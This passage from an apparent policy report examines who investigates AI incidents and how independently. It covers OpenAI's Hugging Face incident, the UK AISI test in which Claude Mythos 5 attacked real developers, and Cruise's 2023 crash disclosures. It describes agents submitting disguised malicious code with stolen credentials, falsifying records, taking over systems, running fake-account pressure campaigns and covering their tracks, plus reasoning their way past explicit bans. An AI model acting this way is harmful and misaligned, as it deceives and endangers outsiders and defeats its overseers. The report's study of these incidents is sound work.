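The researchers admit to three weaknesses in relying on Sol. The first is that it made mistakes, some of which went unnoticed for a while. One of their agents left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. The humans checked as much as they could, but the agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to follow.

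Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a description that made it look harmless. Sol's analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers had a second Sol agent review the case, it suggested that the first analysis might have overstated the problem, wrongly treating approval from the other agents on the message board as a mitigating factor.

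The third weakness is that Sol might have deliberately misled the researchers. They saw no specific sign of this, but they are not confident they would have noticed. Other copies of the same model had joined a group effort to cheat, and reading about that effort might have made Sol more inclined to help.

These weaknesses most affect findings that something rarely or never happened. The researchers report that agents seldom reasoned about hiding from humans, and that none tried to alert a human to the attack. Both conclusions depend on Sol having found the relevant passages among more than a billion tokens. The first is also among the more reassuring findings in the report, so it would have been a good one to check with a different model. The weaknesses matter much less for quoted messages, which a person can check, and for the number of messages on the board, which does not depend on anyone's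 judgement of motive.

The report itself gives reason for caution about such searches. An early search for deception missed the falsified records, which the researchers found in follow-up work. They identified at least 96 affected transcripts, in which the tampering amounted to small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler tampering and found none, but a successful attempt might leave no trace in the transcript. They argue that if agents had progressed from crude tests to perfect forgeries, they would expect to see some intermediate cases. That argument is plausible, but outsiders have little way to check it.

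The limits on scope made it harder to trust the evidence for the questions OpenAI did allow. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, but by July 19 agents had gained enough control over its systems that they could probably have edited or deleted messages. OpenAI treated this later compromise as a separate subject and excluded the transcripts from those days, so the researchers could not check whether any agent had done so. They think important changes are unlikely, because they saw no successful deletions earlier and little reason for agents to try.

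The researchers also ran short of time. They had little chance to read the results of the searches about joint projects and team structures. They read the results on other hacking targets quickly and did not get through much of the final analysis on evading automated security checks. More days on site would have helped, even without more data.

In *OpenAI's Models Went Rogue. Investigating Them Required More AI*, Perrigo (2026) called the dependence a paradox. Greenblatt semi-jokingly called the investigation a "slop-vestigation", after "slop", slang for low-quality AI output. Greenblatt thinks investigations will get harder because agents' ability to carry out large, unwanted projects is growing faster than AI's ability to help people understand them. His forecast is based on one case, but that case may have been easier than future ones because the agents wrote their reasoning in ordinary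 language, they were not generally much more capable than people, and the researchers had no strong reason to expect Sol to sabotage the work.

Without AI, though, an outside investigation would not have been possible on anything like this timescale. A fair comparison is with three people reading roughly five transcripts and guessing about the rest. Using Sol was defensible in August 2026, but it would be much harder to defend if investigators suspected that the models were deliberately working together against people.

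### The dispute over METR's independence

The most awkward evidence about the report's independence is in a footnote, where its authors write that METR's work relies on strong relationships with companies. They say they were aware that the report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this affected "judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. They still stand by their substantive claims and conclusions.

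Investigators rarely disclose this sort of pressure, and readers are better off knowing about it. But they do not say in the footnote which decisions it affected, so a reader who finds a passage mild cannot tell whether the evidence was mild or the investigators were thinking about being invited back. The same concern applies to their praise for OpenAI. They call the exercise "an excellent precedent" for investigations by third parties. It was an excellent precedent for sharing raw transcripts with outsiders during a live investigation, but a much less impressive one for the terms on which outsiders should work.

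Critics immediately objected to those terms. Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credited OpenAI with inviting independent researchers and called the three among the most respected in their field. But they objected that the company responsible for the model had decided "who the investigators were and what they saw". They thought the limits could be legitimate, given how much there was to read, but that OpenAI should not have set them.

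Cotra largely agrees. Jackson and Ford cite her view that the public shouldn't have to rely on companies to bring in investigators or share data voluntarily. She has also called for "rules of the road" that apply to every company, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). As one of the investigators, she praised OpenAI's voluntary cooperation, which is compatible with opposing a system that depends on it.

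Some critics online went further and argued that the researchers should have refused to publish once they learned that the activity had begun before the period they could examine properly. A public refusal would have put pressure on OpenAI, which had an interest in citing an independent report, but it would also have left the public with only OpenAI's account. The researchers got a fourfold increase in transcripts by staying and documenting what was missing, which suggests that they had some bargaining power without walking out. The scope of the investigation, however, did not change.

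Gyges (2026) made a broader attack on METR in September, after Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed embedding evaluators such as METR inside AI companies and compared them to bank supervisors. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges argued that it is not, because METR is too small and too close to the industry, and companies can take away any authority it has.

Gyges quotes METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client would probably have to step aside. Gyges also reports that the charitable funder Coefficient Giving, whose main backers are investors in Anthropic, supported the organisation that METR split off from and funded a programme at the research institute RAND that later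 gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant for METR, but concedes that there is no proof.

This argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A distant financial link to Anthropic's investors gives METR no obvious reason to be lenient toward Anthropic's main competitor. If anything, OpenAI could have objected to the link. But Gyges' other points apply directly to the Hugging Face investigation. METR has about 35 employees, according to Gyges, and it assigned two of them to the investigation. OpenAI could have ended their access at any time.

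METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones, but it acknowledges that it uses "significant free tokens". Gyges replies that tokens are worth money because these companies sell them. That is true, and $400,000 of tokens is a lot for six days' work. But paying would also have been odd, because METR would have been giving the company it was investigating $400,000 to read that company's evidence. Public funding, or a rule that developers must supply whatever computing an investigation needs, would be better.

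The two sides also define independence differently. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes the condition that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Gyges applies the rules for financial auditors, which also cover personal relationships and the interests of an auditor's managers. Few people with the skills to investigate these models would pass the stricter test, because many have worked, lived or studied alongside people at the main companies. This makes an independent body harder to staff, but the conflicts of interest remain.

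Gyges' complaint is partly about the word "check" and whether METR ever claimed to be one. Some years earlier, METR had described its work on GPT-4 and Claude as informal pilots that should not be called audits. Writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worried that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" was premature, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She proposed making the evidence public so that nobody has to rely on an evaluator's private judgement. METR's report on the Hugging Face incident partly does this, with long appendices on methods and limits, but outsiders still cannot read the transcripts.

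### Redactions in METR's other work

METR's other agreements in 2026 show how much the terms can vary, even with one developer. In March, METR (2026) reviewed a safety report by Anthropic and saw the unredacted version. It judged the redactions by their scope, the reasons given for them, the balance between the company's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material was important to the conclusions. This gives readers the valuable opinion of an outsider who has seen the redacted material.

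In September, METR (2026) summarised its assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could then review and edit it, and METR approved the final text, which appeared in Anthropic's document about the model. That arrangement may be fine for a brief product assessment, but it would be bad for an account of an accident.

By November the terms gave METR an explicit right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. METR used that right in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk,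 and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

A right to disclose redactions stops a company from presenting a censored report as complete, but it does not let readers check the reasoning. In the November case, readers could see that METR had reached a conclusion and that most of the best evidence for it was missing, so they had to decide how much to trust METR. They could judge more for themselves in the Hugging Face report, which quoted the agents in thirty excerpts and described many others in detail.

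OpenAI does not seem to have cut METR off after the August report. METR's *Updates* reports, under October 22, that a METR employee and a Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. OpenAI had fired METR's technical contact about three weeks before that date, but the testing may have begun before the firing, so it is unclear whether the dismissals changed the relationship. Still, the test shows that METR could publish unflattering findings about the company and that OpenAI could accommodate outsiders for much longer than six days.

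### METR's own security failures

A developer can reasonably ask whether outsiders will protect its secrets. On August 31, five days after the Hugging Face report, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year, which provide some evidence on this question.

In March an attacker stole an API key that a METR researcher had left on a personal cloud server. An API key is a code that lets software use a developer's AI models and bills the key's owner. The server's login system had failed, exposing it to the internet for several days, and the attacker got the key by asking an AI agent on the server for it. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI developer had given METR for free.

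METR failed to notice because its staff were used to running huge tests and seeing strange errors. The credits were also free, so there was no bill or spending limit to alert them. The key gave access only to models that were already public, and METR reports no further compromise.

The second incident involved material closer to what an investigator holds. In May, METR learned that hackers, possibly looking for access to advanced models, were probing its systems. During the same period, a flaw in its public website made some unpublished data accessible to anyone who found the right method. The data should have come only from public models, but METR had accidentally included some output from more sensitive ones. An outside security researcher found and reported the flaw. METR had taken the vulnerable service down soon after learning of the attack, but put it back online a few days later without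 noticing the problem.

METR believes nobody took sensitive data. The attackers tried the vulnerable service in passing, but METR found no indication that they discovered the flaw. METR's security consultant, Calif, validated its findings on the stolen key. METR has since hired a head of security, separated its public website from its internal systems and added spending alerts where it could.

METR's handling of this looks similar to OpenAI's handling of its own case. METR investigated its own failure with a consultant it had hired, told the public about the March theft five months later, and showed the post to several AI companies before publication, making minor wording changes at their suggestion. The stakes were far lower than in OpenAI's case, and METR had told the affected developer about the theft at the time. But an organisation that calls for outside investigation of AI incidents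 might have asked an outsider to publish a view on its own incident.

This does not mean that developers should keep investigators out. The evidence was not perfectly safe at OpenAI either, because OpenAI had just lost control of part of its network to its own agents. In the Hugging Face case, the researchers studied the transcripts at OpenAI's offices, which limited what a break-in at METR could expose but also let OpenAI decide when they could come back. An investigator that wanted to keep complete transcripts and study them for months without needing the developer's permission would need much better security than METR had in May.

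## The UK AI Security Institute's investigation of its own test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is an obvious candidate to investigate AI incidents because it is a government research body with no AI products to sell, and its staff already test the most advanced models. In July 2026, one of those tests caused an incident, and AISI had to investigate itself.

The test was a cybersecurity challenge in which agents searched a simulated network for a protected piece of data. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents access to the real internet so they could download tools, and switched off the filters that normally stop the models from carrying out cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

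In the worst run, Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, then used fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to approve it. The attempt lasted 34 hours, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026). When someone publicly challenged the change, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also told the maintainer "I don't think your warning is fair", as Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*.

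The maintainer refused the change. The model also sent other people messages and files, some of them harmful. One member of the public was suspicious of the code and opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it acknowledged that some of the actions had a limited effect.

### What AISI admitted in August

On July 28, AISI's security staff noticed data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. They stopped every run within an hour. On August 4, the institute described its mistakes in its *Incident Report*. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. In some runs it had misconfigured the task, so agents wrongly believed they could solve it only by going beyond its limits. AISI added that this could not fully explain the behavior, because some agents did the same thing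 when they had the instructions they needed.

AISI also admitted that it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved, which is its most important admission and the one it explains least. On July 21, OpenAI disclosed its models' role in the Hugging Face incident, and AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on July 25. An outside investigator would want to know whether anyone at AISI discussed cutting off internet access in those four days, and who had originally approved that access. AISI mentions OpenAI's incident in its August post but answers neither question.

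Some of AISI's reassurances are also weaker than they sound. It called itself "a capable organisation with strong safety practices" and pointed out that its own procedures had caught the behaviour, but they took three days to do so. AISI also said that the models were not commercially available in the form it had tested. But according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, Anthropic was supplying Mythos 5 to invited organisations for defensive security work without the safety filters built into its general-release version, so those organisations had something closer to the tested version than the public did.

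Before publishing, AISI told GitHub what had happened. It then worked with GitHub to notify the users the model had dealt with, who would include the maintainer. In its August post, AISI doesn't give the wording or date of the notice, or say whether the maintainer learned that the fake accounts belonged to an Anthropic model in a British government test. The maintainer would have been a useful witness, since nobody else could describe how convincing the fake accounts were. AISI's later study relied on transcripts and experiments, and its methods don't include an interview with the maintainer.

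AISI and GitHub also removed what the agents had left on the site. This protected other users, who might have run the code, but it took away evidence that outsiders could have checked. The most complete record is now the transcripts, which AISI holds.

### Rerunning the attack

On October 23 AISI published a second account, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), with a long technical report. Its researchers wanted to know why Mythos 5 had attacked real people while describing them as characters in the exercise. They could put Mythos 5 back in the same situation and change one thing at a time, which gave them a big advantage over METR, which could not run the research prototype in the Hugging Face case.

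Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) explain the method in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. A model can work with only a limited amount of text at once, so during a long task it periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious change and replaced words such as "persona", which wrongly described real people as part of the exercise. Then they added up to 16 statements suggesting or saying outright that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and that the internet was real.

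Some copies of the model continued the task from the edited summary for up to 50 turns. Another AI model simulated the results of their actions, so nothing reached the internet. The researchers asked other copies whether the attack was allowed and whether it would hurt anyone. They tested nine versions of the summary, with zero to 16 added statements, and ran the task 25 times with each.

After about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But even with all 16 statements, it continued the attack, or at least prepared to, in all 25 runs. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

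Five of the six other models in the main comparison, all but Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5, also often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. This result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between what models said and what they did in just three models, all Anthropic's.

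Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it reached whatever conclusion let it carry on with the task. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument in the models' answers, all favouring the view that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 sometimes argued that the environment must be fake because its clock showed 2026, which was the correct year. This one-sidedness is some evidence of motivated reasoning, but the researchers compiled the list themselves and knew that the maintainer was real, and people notice bad arguments more easily when the conclusion is false.

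The experiment with the explicit ban also bears on AISI's own responsibility. The researchers stress the three runs in which the model ignored the ban, and these are alarming. But the model obeyed it in the other 22, whereas none of the 16 statements of fact tried earlier had ever stopped it. AISI had given its agents no such ban in July. The ban in the experiment was in a summary rather than in the original instructions, and 25 runs are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that one clear sentence from AISI could well have prevented the attack. An investigator with no stake in the test would probably have given this finding more emphasis.

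The main replay experiments also varied what the model knew about the maintainer without changing the task, so they cannot show how much the task's difficulty or AISI's misconfigurations contributed. Järviniemi and colleagues say openly that they concentrated on the model, and AISI had dealt with its security failings elsewhere. Still, AISI tested Anthropic's part in the incident by experiment and covered its own part in a list of lessons.

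To find out whether the attack was a one-off, the researchers also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%, but this figure is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs its reasoning included a statement that the results of its actions were fabricated. The other six models each did so in 8% of runs or less.

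This comparison is the best argument for having a public body do such work. AISI could read the full written reasoning of models from both Anthropic and OpenAI, which neither company would readily show the other. AISI's choice of tools is easier to criticise, because it used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations and classify the results, and Opus 5 was also one of the models being tested. Opus 5's rate was 1%. METR had a similar problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, but AISI had models from two companies and could have used one to check the other.

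### Anthropic's account

In its first public response, Anthropic drew attention to the testing, saying the incident showed the need for "a broader conversation about how to safely evaluate increasingly capable AI agents" (quoted in Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026).

Anthropic was harder on its own model in October. Its report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), came out the same day as AISI's second account and covers all nine runs in which Mythos 5 acted against outsiders. The company called the model's use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). Anthropic also noted that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access and that the usual safeguards were off.

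| | AISI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Part in the incident | Designed and ran the test | Trained the model |
| Evidence it held alone | Security alerts, and the staff who set up the test | Training records, and the staff who trained the model |
| Evidence they shared | Unredacted transcripts, for a few researchers | Unredacted transcripts, for a few researchers |
| Main subject in October | One attack, replayed with changes, and 100 simulated challenges | The nine runs with actions against outsiders |
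| Own failings it described | Open internet access, weak monitoring, a misconfigured task, missing instructions | A model that deceived people and exceeded its task |

AISI had run the test, so this time the developer needed access from the investigator. But AISI still could not establish why Mythos 5 reasoned as it did. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching convenient conclusions that let it finish its tasks. They call their evidence relatively indirect, because they lacked information about how Anthropic trained the model.

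The two organisations agree that Mythos 5 behaved worst. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about why newer Claude models did better. Anthropic may have trained the newer models better, or the models may have realised that they were being tested. AISI could not tell which. In the simulated challenges, Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs that it might be in a test of its alignment, and the newer models did so much more often. Anthropic has training records that might help settle the question, but it also has a commercial interest in better training being the explanation.

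AISI describes Anthropic's analysis as independent, but Järviniemi and colleagues say that they worked closely with Anthropic and that both groups shared and discussed their findings. This probably made both reports more accurate. It also makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement between two separate investigations would be.

### Whether a public body is independent

AISI has no share price to protect and does not compete with Anthropic, so it avoids some of the conflicts of interest that affected OpenAI's investigation. But it depends on developers for access, and a company that disliked a report could offer less access next time. AISI describes its security work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary, and has published joint research with Anthropic. It also belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, whose job includes helping the country's technology industry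 grow.

The main difficulty in July was that AISI was investigating its own conduct. It had designed the test, left the internet connected and failed to notice the attack for three days. Its reputation, and developers' willingness to trust it with unfiltered models, depended partly on how it explained those decisions. Public ownership does not remove this conflict of interest, because any body that both runs dangerous tests and investigates incidents will eventually have to investigate itself.

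AISI's strongest reply is its record. It published within a week of discovering the incident, when an outside team might still have been negotiating its terms, and it listed mistakes that nobody had forced it to disclose. It could rerun the model, and its results were unflattering to a company it depends on. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it responded by pausing its riskiest cybersecurity tests for about two months while it restricted internet access and added live monitoring, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. iTnews reported that AISI had searched about 40,000 transcripts of past tests for similar behaviour. In September AISI published *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), which reports its pre-release check of that model for the same behaviour, this time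 entirely in simulation.

That is a good reason to involve AISI in working out why a model misbehaved, but a much weaker reason to let AISI make the final judgment on its own decisions, because rerunning a model cannot explain them.

AISI seems to accept this, since it said in August that it intended to have METR conduct an independent review and that the two were still working out the scope. By October AISI was giving METR the transcripts and relevant access, but METR does not appear to have published a review by early December. For a separate investigation of Anthropic's other incidents, METR secured an initial eight weeks and permission for employees to share confidential information. Unless the AISI review includes interviews with the staff who approved open internet access, METR will mostly be checking the part of the incident that AISI and Anthropic have already studied.

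## Cruise's account of its 2023 robotaxi crash

In 2026 OpenAI and AISI largely decided for themselves what to tell the public about their incidents. Cruise, General Motors' driverless taxi company, had less freedom in 2023 because it needed government permits to run its cars in California. It still did not tell most officials the most damaging fact about its worst crash, and about three weeks later it lost its driverless permits.

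At about 9:29 p.m. on October 2, 2023, a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, where an empty Cruise car ran over her. The car stopped for less than a tenth of a second before its software began a manoeuvre meant to get it out of traffic, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived. The Nissan's driver fled.

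### What Cruise knew and what it said

Cruise had nearly all the evidence. The car's cameras and other sensors had recorded the crash. Police let Cruise take the car back to its premises instead of impounding it, in exchange for a 14-second video that did not show the dragging. The full 45-second video was ready by 2:14 a.m., although nobody at Cruise got a notification until 6:28. By then an engineer had worked out from the sensor data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, and posted this in the company's emergency chat channel. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before Cruise began briefing officials later that morning.

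These details come from an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose report Cruise (2024) filed with the state the following January. The firm also reconstructed what Cruise had told each audience, including three regulators. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued permits for driverless cars, the California Public Utilities Commission authorised companies to carry passengers in them, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) enforced federal safety rules.

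| Audience | What Cruise said or showed on October 3 | When Cruise supplied the full video |
|---|---|---|
| Press | A 21-second video ending at the impact, and a statement that the car then came to a complete stop | Not supplied |
| NHTSA | A video call in which the playback failed, then a written report that omitted the dragging | The same afternoon |
| DMV | A video that Cruise says was the full version, with glitches; the DMV says it ended at the car's first stop | October 13 |
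| Utilities commission | A phone call that left out the dragging; the two sides dispute whether Cruise offered to show the video | October 19 |
| City police, fire and transport agencies | The full video, several times and without glitches | Shown on October 3 |

Cruise staff planned to play the full video for officials and wait for questions. Notes from their preparation for the NHTSA call record a senior lawyer's view of the dragging as "Biggest issue candidly". But the engineer who played the video had a poor internet connection, the picture froze or went blank, and nobody told the officials what they had missed.

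Even a clear video might not have been enough for viewers to notice the dragging. One Cruise vice-president said she had not known about the dragging when she helped show the video to an adviser to the mayor. She first noticed the car's second movement during that meeting.

Cruise's treatment of the press looks more deliberate. Senior leaders learned of the dragging early on October 3, discussed correcting the company's public statement and decided not to. One employee described them as "leaning towards not sharing unless we're backed into a corner". That afternoon, staff were still telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately. The leaders were preoccupied with early news reports that blamed Cruise and left out the Nissan. They had a fair complaint about those misleading reports, but Cruise's own account was also misleading.

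### How the omission came out

Cruise could not control what the public learned about the crash because too many people outside the company had some of the information. City officials had watched the full video on the first day. On October 4 the president of the city's Board of Supervisors told a Forbes reporter that, as he understood it, the car had dragged the woman at least 20 feet. Cruise chose not to respond when the reporter asked about this, and Forbes published the claim on October 6. A Cruise engineer had warned colleagues that outsiders could discover the dragging by comparing the company's video with bystanders' footage of where the car ended up.

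NHTSA staff discovered the dragging when they watched the video Cruise had sent them. The DMV later said it had learned of the movement from another government agency. The DMV asked for the full video on October 10, and three days later Cruise showed it a different compilation that lacked the clearest camera angles of the dragging. According to Cruise staff, a DMV official immediately objected that this was not the video the department had seen, and asked for the nine-camera version. Cruise uploaded the full version later that day. If the staff remember the objection correctly, it supports Cruise's claim that it opened the full video on October 3, though it does not show that the video played to the end.

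The agencies were also sharing information. Staff at the California Public Utilities Commission learned on October 11 that the DMV was trying to get a longer video, according to the commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner’s and Assigned Administrative Law Judge’s Ruling* (2023). Cruise sent the commission the full video eight days later, on the deadline for answering a formal data request.

| Date | Authority | Action |
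|---|---|---|
| October 16, 2023 | NHTSA | Opens an investigation into how Cruise cars behave around pedestrians |
| October 24, 2023 | DMV | Suspends Cruise's permits for driverless testing and commercial service, which also suspends its authority to carry passengers without a driver |
| June 20, 2024 | Utilities commission | Fines Cruise $112,500 |
| September 30, 2024 | NHTSA | Announces a $1.5 million penalty and two years of extra reporting |
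| November 14, 2024 | Department of Justice | Announces a $500,000 criminal fine and a three-year deferred prosecution agreement |

The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) listed unsafe cars and misrepresented safety information among the grounds for suspension. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide within days and recalled 950 of its driving systems in November.

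The state fined Cruise $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had withheld the full facts, the maximum allowed, according to Claims Journal (2024). The commission's earlier ruling had also cited a law with penalties of up to $100,000 per offence and a rule that each day counts separately. If both applied, the maximum would have been $1.5 million.

NHTSA's *Consent Order* required Cruise to pay a penalty and to report to the agency every 90 days on its mileage, software updates, traffic violations and safety measures. Cruise also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them.

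The criminal charge concerned the written report that Cruise sent NHTSA on October 3. Federal rules required a description of what happened before, during and after the crash, but Cruise omitted the dragging. Cruise had sent the full video about an hour before the report, but that did not excuse the false account. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* notes that Cruise did not correct the omission in its follow-up report ten days after the crash. Under the deferred prosecution agreement, prosecutors could revive the charge if Cruise broke conditions that included cooperating with government investigations and running a safety compliance programme.

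The three fines total about $2.1 million, roughly a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured woman, according to SFist (2024). Losing the permits seems to have hurt the company much more. Fortune (2024) reported that General Motors replaced nearly all of Cruise's management and laid off nearly a quarter of its almost 4,000 employees. NBC Bay Area's *CPUC orders Cruise to pay $112,500 in penalties* reported that Cruise's passenger permit was still suspended when the commission fined the company in June 2024.

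### The report Cruise paid for

Cruise hired Quinn Emanuel on October 25, the day after the suspension. *GM admits to ‘numerous’ failings in Cruise robotaxi debacle* (Welch, 2024) reports that the firm's clients were Cruise, its holding company and GM, and that Cruise paid the bill. The firm was to examine what Cruise had told officials and the press, but not the safety of the cars.

The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They report that Cruise gave them unlimited access, but they had no power to make anyone talk, and they lost witnesses because of layoffs. Cruise had already announced the layoffs, on December 14, when the lawyers learned about two remote operators who had seen signs that the car moved after the impact. According to notes from an earlier internal interview, one of them had said, "You could see and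 hear the bumps". One operator declined to speak to the lawyers and the other did not reply. The lawyers didn't interview any regulators, so for the disputed meetings they relied mainly on the memories and messages of Cruise's staff.

They concluded that the evidence did not establish that anyone at Cruise had intended to mislead regulators. They blamed poor leadership, bad judgement, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. Their main argument was that Cruise had sent the full video to NHTSA and shown it to city agencies on the same day, which would make little sense if it was trying to hide the dragging from the DMV.

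This is a good argument that there was no company-wide plan to deceive the DMV, but a weaker one that no individual intended to. Two interviewees gave second-hand accounts of a colleague's relief after the DMV meeting, including the phrase "we dodged a bullet". The lawyers replied, correctly, that relief afterwards does not prove an intention to deceive beforehand. But if the accounts are accurate, at least one employee believed that the DMV had missed the dragging and did not tell the agency.

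Ten months after the report came out, Cruise admitted the federal charge of providing a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation. The prosecutors' summary describes much the same events as the report Cruise had paid Quinn Emanuel to write, but by admitting the charge, Cruise accepted a harsher conclusion about its conduct than the report's. The admission doesn't prove that the lawyers were wrong, because a company may admit a charge to avoid a trial.

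Cruise also hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause. Exponent inspected the car, met Cruise's engineers and went through the recorded data frame by frame. It relied on material from Cruise and said it could not guarantee that the material was complete.

Exponent's findings on the first impact favoured Cruise. The car started braking 0.25 seconds before impact. It would have had to start 0.78 seconds before impact to avoid hitting the woman, at about the moment she landed in its lane. Exponent thought a human driver would probably have hit her too.

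The findings on the dragging were much worse for Cruise. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors detected only the woman's raised leg. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over when it should have made an emergency stop. Because of a map error, the software also failed to identify that the car was already in an acceptable place to stop. The car finally stopped after its sensors detected a mismatch in how its wheels were turning. Exponent concluded that an attentive human would have known that something had hit the car and would not have driven on without checking.

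To protect confidential business information, the public copy of Exponent's report omits most of the detailed analysis of why the car moved again. Readers can see the conclusions but cannot check much of the reasoning behind them.

Cruise had strong reasons to publish such embarrassing material. To get its permits back, it had to give the DMV an analysis of the crash and a detailed explanation of why it had not shared complete data at first. It had told the California Public Utilities Commission that it expected to publish the findings, and the commission then ordered it to attach the report to its settlement request and provide someone who could answer questions about it. Smart Cities Dive reported that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating.

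Cruise waived legal privilege for the report and for about a month of its in-house lawyers' communications about the crash. The waiver did not cover communications with outside law firms or with GM. Prosecutors later gave Cruise credit for publishing the findings and sharing privileged documents.

By January most of the senior leaders whom Quinn Emanuel criticised had also left. Their successors could accept a severe report about people who no longer worked there and use it to show that the company had changed. The lawyers wrote much less about GM. Smith (2024), in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, pointed out that the lawyers quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but reported nothing about GM's. GM was both Cruise's owner and a client of the law firm, so its discussions were an obvious thing for an independent investigator to examine. According to SFist, San Francisco's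 transport agency asked the utilities commission for an independent investigation, but the commission declined and relied on Quinn Emanuel's report.

### What an AI developer faces

The suspension was a good way to obtain evidence. An investigator who issues a subpoena has to know roughly what to ask for, and a company can answer narrowly. The DMV instead barred Cruise from running driverless cars in California until the company produced an explanation that satisfied the department. The DMV also limited the damage to Cruise by letting it keep testing cars with a human safety driver.

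Frontier AI developers in the United States do not need a comparable permit to train a model, test it internally or sell access to it. After the Hugging Face incident, no agency could withhold a permit until OpenAI explained what its staff knew in May and June. A permit required only for selling models would not have helped, since both that incident and AISI's happened during tests. California, by contrast, required permits for testing driverless cars on public roads as well as for selling rides in them.

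The threat of losing a licence can also make a company hide more. Cruise was trying to expand in San Francisco when the crash happened, which gave it a reason to play down its car's part. The threat works much better when officials can find out what happened in other ways. Firefighters, police and bystanders with phones were at the crash scene. When an AI agent breaks into a company's servers, the nearest equivalent is the victim's logs, which Hugging Face had but another victim might not.

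AI developers face several authorities with separate powers, as the federal and state inquiries into the Hugging Face incident show. That makes it riskier for a developer to give them different accounts. But these authorities became involved after the incident, whereas Cruise's regulators already met the company regularly and knew what a crash report should contain.

Developers can also face penalties for false statements, because the federal law against falsifying records to obstruct an investigation applies beyond car companies. Cruise's omission was easier to punish, though, because NHTSA had specified what the company had to describe and when. OpenAI left the earlier warnings out of its first account of the Hugging Face incident, but that account was a public announcement, and OpenAI chose what to include.

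Cruise's habits may be common in the industry that AI developers come from. Luu, an engineer who published a commentary on the Quinn Emanuel report, thinks the conduct the report condemns is normal at technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more transparent than most large ones. This is one engineer's impression, but it suggests that replacing a few managers would not be enough.

Some people watched a 45-second video of the Cruise crash without noticing that the car had dragged someone. Important evidence will be even harder to spot in AI incidents. Officials would have little chance of finding the one important passage in a transcript of several million tokens, so a developer that hands over complete records should also have to point out any important passages it already knows about.

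## The US Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022 to 2025

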